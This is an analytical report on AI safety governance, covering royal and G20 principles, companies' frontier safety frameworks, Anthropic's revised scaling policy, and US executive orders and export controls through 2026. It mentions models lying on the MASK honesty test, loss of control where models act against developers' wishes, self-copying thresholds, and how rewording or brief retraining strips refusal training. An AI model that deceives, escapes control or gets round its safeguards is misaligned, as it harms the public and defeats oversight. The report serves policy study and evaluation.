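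The ten principles range from "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" to sharing the benefits and burdens of AI fairly. *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) lists them all and notes that most are statements few people would dispute. Under the more specific practical guidance, anyone affected by a major decision on health, education, justice or security in which AI played a part should have a human to appeal to (Thesis9, 2026). Decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or freedom should stay with a human, according to *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026).

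Armies, courts and hospitals would have to apply most of that guidance. For frontier developers, the relevant principles are prudence and AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported that developers should also address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". None of the published principles specifies a threshold, a test that a model must pass, or when a company should hold a model back. The principles contain considerably less on mitigation than several of the same companies had promised in Seoul two and a half years earlier.

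Press accounts disagree about who signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, follows the BBC in calling Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signatories. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, supports Faisal's account. It names those companies and Amazon as having sent participants who contributed to the text. It also quotes George Osborne of OpenAI, who said the company welcomed the principles. Welcoming a text that its staff helped to write commits a company less than signing it would, and gives critics less to hold the company to.

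LaCasse thought it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. The Ditchley Foundation says explicitly that it did not mean to prescribe a system of regulation, and no outside body will check compliance. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but said engineers would have to put it into practice by deciding who is accountable at each stage, monitoring systems as they change, and being ready to intervene. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed it. But Thesis9 reported that he told the BBC recent cyberattacks showed companies could not keep acting as if the decisions were theirs alone.

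The principles are too recent to have changed any company's conduct. They may give journalists and campaigners a text to quote when a developer falls short, as Thesis9 suggests, but the White House and Seoul promises already gave them one, and those were more precise.

### The Manchester Compact

Four days before the reception at Buckingham Palace, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an agreement between governments, the Manchester Compact on AI. He wants the G20 group of major economies to adopt it at their November 2027 summit, when Britain will hold the presidency. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, had reported in September that Burnham was presenting Britain as an honest broker. The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a better forum than Seoul for binding the main rivals but also makes it harder to agree on anything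 demanding.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should have reason to be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

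The ability to step in is a form of mitigation, and outside checks on how developers manage risk would go beyond the self-assessment in the Seoul pledge. Much depends on details that do not exist yet, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute has already told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A standard that required developers to prove their models controllable might therefore be impossible to meet with today's methods.

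Governments, rather than companies, would sign the Compact. In the meantime, Burnham has asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations, but companies don't have to comply with the request or accept the offer. He spoke to Hassabis and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, before announcing the plan.

When a parliamentary committee asked whether Britain would have its own AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government reasons that most frontier developers are based abroad, and that an international standard would apply to them wherever they train their models. It also worries that a British law passed alone might lead some of them to withhold their products from Britain, a fear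 Jonathan Reynolds expressed when rejecting compulsory testing.

The argument is somewhat persuasive for a medium-sized market, but the EU and California have legislated without waiting for an international agreement. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law, with duties proportionate to risk and stronger independent oversight. In its November reply, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten security rules for essential services and data centres, but Burnham accepted that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI.

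British governments have postponed this decision before. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak's government rejected a "rush to regulate" on principle and planned no AI bill, according to Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*. The government elected in 2024 promised rules for the most powerful models but had not introduced them by the time Burnham spoke. Burnham's government has set no timetable for a bill, although he conceded that AI may advance too quickly for safeguards to wait until the Manchester summit.

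## The safety frameworks companies wrote after the Seoul summit

The Seoul pledge left each company to write its own safety framework, and METR counted twelve in 2025. Most follow the pattern Anthropic set in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company names a dangerous capability that a future model might have, describes the safeguards it would then need, and promises to stop if they are not ready. How much a framework reduces risk depends on how firm each part of that promise is and on what the company does when a model reaches the named capability.

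### How a framework works

Companies usually work in two stages, according to their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. They first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a typical threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. The matching safeguards include programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers, payments to outsiders who find ways around the screening, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless the safeguards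 it needed were in place.

A framework for Heron might set the threshold at breaking into half of the test networks, and forbid the release of a model that crossed it until a guard stopped at least 90 of 100 attempts by outside testers. Heron crossed that threshold with 60 break-ins. The framework would have forbidden release with the first guard, which stopped 80 attempts, and allowed it with the retrained one, which stopped 94. Anyone who knew the two limits and the test results could have checked the decision, but real frameworks almost never include a minimum for the guard.

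### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary provision. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it would accept from each kind of risk. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them for consistency.

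Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Amazon and Microsoft 18% each, Nvidia and xAI 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers urge caution about G42's third place because SaferAI had helped the company write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied, for each criterion, the best provision that any of the twelve had already adopted. The answer was 51%, almost three times the median. The four groups of criteria carry equal weight:

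| Group of criteria | Median | Highest single company | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating them | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The combined figure for analysis looks too low. It equals OpenAI's score, although G42 earned 90% on one criterion in that group and OpenAI earned only 10%. The true figure must be somewhat higher, so the overall figure must also be somewhat above 51%.

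Companies scored slightly higher on risk treatment than on risk identification, so on paper they are weak at every stage, not just at reducing the risks they find. But the comparison makes mitigation look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues count the frequency and thoroughness of a company's capability tests under treatment, and Anthropic earned full marks there for specifying how often it would test. Identification includes things most companies had not attempted, such as searching for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed, on which no company scored above 10%.

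The gap between the median and the best available practice is widest in governance. Only Anthropic describes a position like a bank's chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve frameworks give internal auditors no role. Appointing a risk officer requires no scientific breakthrough, so the field's youth is a poor excuse for these scores.

### Where mitigation is thin

The frameworks differ most on protecting a model from theft. Amazon scored 74% for nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Naver described no measures and xAI claimed only to have "implemented appropriate information security standards", and both scored zero.

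No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse. Google DeepMind lists measures that its response "may include". OpenAI describes "potential safeguards" in some detail without committing to them. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 was specific about the protections for its less capable models, but for the next level up it mostly described the result the protections should achieve. No company set a measurable standard for these safeguards, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. If a company promises only to develop a safeguard later, or to apply one "as appropriate", outsiders have no specific commitment to judge it against when the model arrives.

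Safeguards against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, are the weakest part of the frameworks. The median score was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Companies mostly described research they were doing or hoped to do, and did not make clear whether it had to succeed before they trained a model that needed it. Google DeepMind declined to set a limit on acceptable risk from misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for them "exploratory".

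The promises to stop also have gaps. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest on this criterion, with 50% each. OpenAI would "halt further development" at its critical threshold, but did not explain what would happen to models already in use. Meta would stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival had an equally dangerous model. xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to weigh their safeguards against those of competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses could let the whole industry lower its standards.

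Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five of the frameworks in 2025 and found that none stated how much residual risk the company would accept. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimate of the chance of a catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. Without a stated limit, nobody can work out a company's mitigation gap from its framework. The three write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think that anyone who built superintelligence today would probably cause a disaster, but their finding about residual risk does not depend on that view.

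The SaferAI scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. xAI, for example, promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The scores also show whether a provision exists but not whether it is good, so a company could earn credit for a threshold set too high to catch anything. Rankings depend on what the assessor counts. Meta scored a point above Google DeepMind on SaferAI's scale, but AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI benchmark is also deliberately demanding, because it draws on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop, so the gap between the median score and what rivals already promise is better evidence of neglect than the low scores.

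### Why finding a danger is easier than fixing it

Part of the explanation is technical. The Frontier Model Forum has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its members' safeguards, yet its report on them describes many limitations. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but the biology that helps someone modify a pathogen is also useful for designing vaccines. A model may also infer the missing knowledge from harmless sources, or a user may supply it. Researchers have tried to make trained models "unlearn" particular knowledge, but a little further training can restore it.

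Training a model to refuse dangerous requests has a similar weakness. An attacker who can retrain the model can sometimes undo this training with a few dozen harmful examples, and rewording a request can get round it without any retraining. Developers therefore add other safeguards, such as screening programs and checks on who may use the model. Safeguards have to keep working against attackers who learn from each failure, whereas one successful test is enough to reveal a danger.

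Companies have also reported their test results in ways that hide whether their safeguards worked. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) distinguish tests run before a model's safeguards are in place, which show how dangerous it could be, from tests run afterwards, which show how much the safeguards help. Of the companies they examined, only OpenAI had published both, for its o1 model. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that seldom refused requests, but had not published results with the safeguards on. Google had published only results with safeguards on for Gemini 1.5. Meta offered one vague sentence on weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

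Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment on four models to show how incomplete test results can mislead readers. They first asked harmless-looking questions that measure knowledge useful for chemical weapons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered between 70% and 75% correctly, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers then rewrote the questions as requests a weapon-maker might send. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the first results would have thought the two OpenAI models equally risky.

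The experiment was a demonstration, and the team used the released models because it had no access to versions without safeguards. All four models are now old, but the transparency index of late 2025 found that few companies were yet publishing evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

The rest of the explanation is commercial. Safeguards can make a model less useful, and waiting for them delays a launch. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes what companies did when their frameworks interfered with a product. The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the article, campaigns for stricter rules, and the companies dispute some of its conclusions.

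The xAI case is the clearest because the company's framework set a numerical limit. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models do.

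OpenAI's dispute, in February 2026, was about the wording of its framework. The company classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which seemed to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently over long periods. It added that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, found the wording clear. The same month, Google released an upgraded reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that more than doubled the previous model's score on a well-known puzzle test. Google first pointed to safety tests of the earlier model, and later said it had run additional tests. In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the product also decided what its rule meant.

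### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic had been adjusting its policy since 2023. In the first version, it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but Collman and colleagues found that promise missing from a later version. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also decided that a model able to copy itself and survive without help would prompt more testing, instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards.

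Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic had previously promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if one careful company stops development alone, the world may become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

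The difference between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it promises to do itself is clearest at the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that even expert teams with moderate resources could not use or steal the model to cause that harm. This would probably require security at about level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe that level as protection against thieves working for a state. Anthropic itself promises only to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on the threat.

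Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. As Williams and Freund explain, this reverses the old policy, under which Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it is well ahead.

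In return, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models, and on internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Each report must give the company's view of the risk that remains after mitigation and whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, its board and an independent trust must approve the report. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. A separate Roadmap lists goals for security and other safeguards, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

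The revision thus strengthened Anthropic's duty to describe risks but weakened its duty to reduce them. It removed no safeguard already in use. The company made four more revisions over the next five months, according to the list of changes in version 3.4 of July 2026.

Anthropic had also written a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before California's law took effect. Gallagher considers it much less detailed than the main policy, with levels of risk but no binding mitigations for them. If so, Anthropic's detailed promises were in the main policy, which had no legal force.

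### Pressure to declare a model safe

Holden Karnofsky helped to devise this kind of policy in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3.0. His essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the fullest defence of the change. People generally expected the old policy's next thresholds to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought a model might reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without halting development, possibly for years.

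An employee who said a model had crossed the threshold would therefore have been calling for a halt that rivals would ignore. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the temptation.

Karnofsky also doubts that a halt would have alarmed anyone. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects companies to remain in this "grey zone" for a long time, and thinks a company that halted there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

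The same essay contains some of the best evidence that a voluntary policy made a developer mitigate a risk. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks for weapons-related requests without a policy very like the old one. Researchers prioritised the screening programs because the policy required results. Product teams then had to run the programs cheaply, install them on partners' platforms, and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Karnofsky is unsure whether the effort was worth it. His recollection as an insider is hard to check, and he wants to show that such policies can work, but he was arguing for a looser policy, which gave him less reason to exaggerate what the strict one had achieved.

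Critics first objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, and argued that a policy is not a commitment if the company can change it whenever its leaders dislike the consequences. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the policy, and that for many supporters the promise to pause was the whole point.

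Karnofsky answered that his earlier writing had always allowed for escape clauses, that people should expect a new kind of policy to change radically, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. A footnote in the old policy did contain an escape clause. But Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

They were hostile to version 3.0 at first but warmed to it, because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and they preferred an honest policy to one it would not follow. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. They also point out that a company that blames its rivals' conduct for its own limits should push harder for regulation.

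Karnofsky's account of the pressure is convincing, but it supports a different remedy at least as well. The pressure arose because the people who judged whether a model was dangerous worked for the company that would be burdened if they decided it was. Anthropic responded by reducing that burden. An outside examiner with the final say would have dealt with the conflict of interest and left the duty to mitigate in place. No such body existed, and one company could not have created it for its rivals. Karnofsky accepts the conclusion that regulators might draw from the episode: "We can't leave this up to the companies."

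### Risks noticed and risks reduced among AI's users

A survey by McKinsey and Stanford University's AI Index offers a rough comparison from the wider economy. People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations answered it between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). They came from many industries, and none were in China. Most of their organisations use AI without building it, so their answers are weak evidence about frontier developers. The figures below, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), give the share of respondents who considered each risk relevant and the share whose organisations were actively mitigating it.

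| Risk | Relevant | Actively mitigated | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 53% | 10 |
| Personal privacy | 54% | 44% | 10 |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 51% | 40% | 11 |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | 44% | 29% | 15 |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% | 13 |

For every risk in the survey, more respondents were aware of it than were mitigating it. McKinsey highlights intellectual property and privacy, but the gap was widest for AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. For businesses that use AI, this is the equivalent of loss of control, the risk on which frontier developers also scored worst. Among the seven risks in the table, the gap was smallest for inaccuracy, which a business notices quickly because wrong answers annoy its customers. Respondents decided for themselves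 what counted as mitigation, so one who had only warned staff and one who had installed an expensive technical control could have given the same answer.

Survey respondents also reported which rules influenced their organisations' decisions about responsible AI. The most common answer was the EU's data protection law, at 60%, down from 65% a year earlier, followed by the EU AI Act at 43%. Among voluntary standards, 36% named ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and 33% named the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Only 16% cited the OECD's AI principles, which governments endorsed in 2019, and 12% reported no influence.

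Binding law led the list of influences, but respondents did not have to name anything they did differently because of it. Stanford HAI also reports that 21% cited a US executive order on AI, slightly more than the year before, although President Biden's order lost its force in early 2025. Some respondents may have had a later order in mind.

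## US executive orders from 2023 to 2026

A US president can respond to AI risks without Congress, but an executive order can compel a company only where the Constitution or an existing statute gives the government that power. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, because no law allowed it. Presidents who want to influence AI developers therefore look for older laws they can apply to AI, attach conditions to federal money, or ask companies to cooperate. Joe Biden and Donald Trump have tried all three since 2023.

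### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. He used the Defense Production Act to bind frontier developers. The Mercatus Center describes the act as a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. It is best known for letting presidents put military orders ahead of civilian ones in factories, but it also lets the government demand information from companies.

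*Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to require ongoing reports from companies building or planning to build models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, so at first the requirement mostly applied to models that companies were still planning or training. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

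Developers had to tell the government about their training runs, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance on testing, this covered only tests a company had already run on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and self-copying, so a company that had not tested for one of these dangers had nothing to report on it.

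The order required a company to give only "a description" of any steps it had taken to meet safety objectives. If Heron had been large enough to be covered, its developer could have reported the 60 break-ins, described a guard that let through 20 of every 100 attacks, and released the model. Adding a guard did not remove the duty to report, because the order covered dangerous models even if they came with safeguards. This was sensible, since safeguards can fail.

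Biden used other powers for other parts of the order. He relied on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks to propose that American cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on their machines, as he told Congress in a message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. He also used federal funding, directing agencies that fund life-science research to require grant-holders to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. This requirement could make a weapon harder to build even if an AI model had explained how to make it, but it applied to laboratories and their suppliers, not to AI developers.

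The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024 and proposed that September to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Biden's order did not let officials require a developer to fix anything. Because companies reported to the government and not to the public, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ever persuaded one to do so.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The reporting requirement had lasted less than 15 months. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could restore the requirement, but developers no longer had to report their tests to any federal agency under the Act.

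Voluntary testing continued because the access that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the US AI Safety Institute did not depend on the order's reporting duty. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), continued under Trump, with a process that the Biden administration had established, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some on versions with weakened safeguards so that testers could see what the models could do.

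The voluntary testing programme outlasted the binding one and grew after the binding one ended, which is a point in favour of voluntary action. However, developers could leave the testing programme whenever they liked, whereas they could not lawfully ignore a demand under the Defense Production Act.

### The order against state laws

By late 2025 several states had passed AI laws, and Trump wanted Congress to override them. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reports that the Senate rejected a pause on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July, and that an attempt to put one in a defence bill failed in December. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks to limit state regulation of AI.

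The text, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, does not cancel any state law, because a president has no power to do that. It directs federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund.
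- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that would not agree to suspend such laws.
- The communications regulator was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state ones.

Trump also ordered his advisers to draft a national law for Congress. The draft could not override state rules on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. The named exceptions did not include catastrophic risk from frontier models.

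The order requires nothing of developers. If the task force won its cases before Congress passed a national standard, developers would have fewer binding duties than before. Zivkovic, Holmstrand and Urfirer (2025), in *White House Launches National Framework Seeking To Preempt State AI Regulation*, expected long litigation over the constitutional questions. California's frontier AI law, the kind of law the order threatened, took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

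### Voluntary review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No government had told it to do so. The announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The administration drafted an order in response, but Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access to a model before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, reduced this to 30 days.

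The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners, and can help officials pick those partners. The order explicitly rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence.

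The review can still reduce harm if hospitals, banks and software companies get a powerful hacking model before everyone else, because they can use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs. Both measures protect the targets of an attack but don't change the model. The classified test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen might never qualify for review under the order.

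Staff presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), and it was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The companies at the meeting could not photograph or scan the document.

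People familiar with the framework say reviewers may ask developers to submit a model that is nearly ready for launch, which officials from different agencies would examine. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who uses it, and the company's own employees would have limited access. If this is accurate, the framework would partly fill a gap in most earlier schemes, which ignored what developers do with a model before release. But the order does not give reviewers the right to demand changes to the model. According to another Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), the framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that unreleased models cause.

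The framework apparently does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Early access does little for defenders if a Chinese developer publishes a comparable model without warning, and Nolan notes that such models worry Washington most. The Congressional Research Service adds that a developer may decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find a problem.

Both supporters and opponents of stricter federal rules have criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued that rules cannot protect the public if only the companies have read them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". The classified part of the test is easier to defend because publishing it might help attackers, but that does not explain why the definition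 of a covered model or the list of trusted partners has to be secret too. In June, officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it tested, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The Trump administration signed an order that ruled out compulsory licences for new models. Ten days later, it imposed a compulsory licence on Anthropic under a different law.

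On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic now needed a licence to share its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models with any foreign national anywhere in the world. Cyber Security News, a trade publication, reports that the legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The letter also cited a regulation meant to keep American technology from foreign military-intelligence services.

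Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter applied to foreign staff at American customers and at Anthropic. A company that sells a model over the internet rarely knows its users' nationalities. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling access to both models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Americans also lost access, although the letter did not prohibit their use of the models.

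The legal argument was strained. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, found some factual support for it in the models' reported ability to attack computers. But the military-intelligence regulation applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers.

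The department lifted its controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) quotes him as having determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place". This suggests that safeguards mattered to the decision, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic had added any since 12 June or had only shown officials the existing ones. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

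Few cases offer such clear evidence that an official order changed a developer's conduct. Anthropic withdrew two products it was selling, at an obvious cost, within hours of a specific instruction. Its earlier caution over Mythos Preview shows that it might have restricted a model without an order, but it had no other reason to withdraw these two from everyone that day.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

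Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The outlet's source said the model had abilities similar to those of Mythos.

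OpenAI agreed, and wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the norm. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that everyone would get access on 9 July, just under two weeks after the preview began.

The request to wait seems to have delayed the model's wider release, which OpenAI would probably have made in June otherwise. There is much less evidence that the request changed the model itself. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before the preview and planned to keep testing them during it, partly to stop them from blocking harmless work. In its announcement, OpenAI does not attribute any safeguard to a fault that government testers found.

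It is also debatable how voluntary the delay was. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July quotes a White House official as insisting that "no such permission is required or granted". But Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and his department had just forced a competitor's products off the market. OpenAI was already working with officials before that happened, so fear of the same treatment cannot be the only reason it cooperated, though it knew what the government could do if it refused.

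### Whether orders can stand in for a law

The best argument for executive action is its speed. The Commerce Department took two models off the market in a day, while Congress has debated federal AI rules for years. If a newly released model were helping criminals attack hospitals, a president would need something like the Commerce Department's power because Congress would take too long to pass a bill.

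The reach of executive action depends on what older laws cover. Export law concerns foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, the June letter would have left an American criminal free to use Mythos 5. The Defense Production Act let Biden demand information, and he did not try to extend it to a rule on which models were safe enough to release. Officials can also treat similar products differently. Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, although the administration had much the same concern about their models. A competitor would have learned from these two cases that the government might intervene, but not what level of safety would satisfy it.

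None of these measures has proved durable. Biden's reporting duty ended with a change of president, and Trump's own export controls lasted less than three weeks. Some safeguards take months to build, and a developer has less reason to invest in them if the duty may end before the work is finished. A president can revoke an order alone, whereas repealing a statute requires a majority in both houses of Congress and usually the president's signature.

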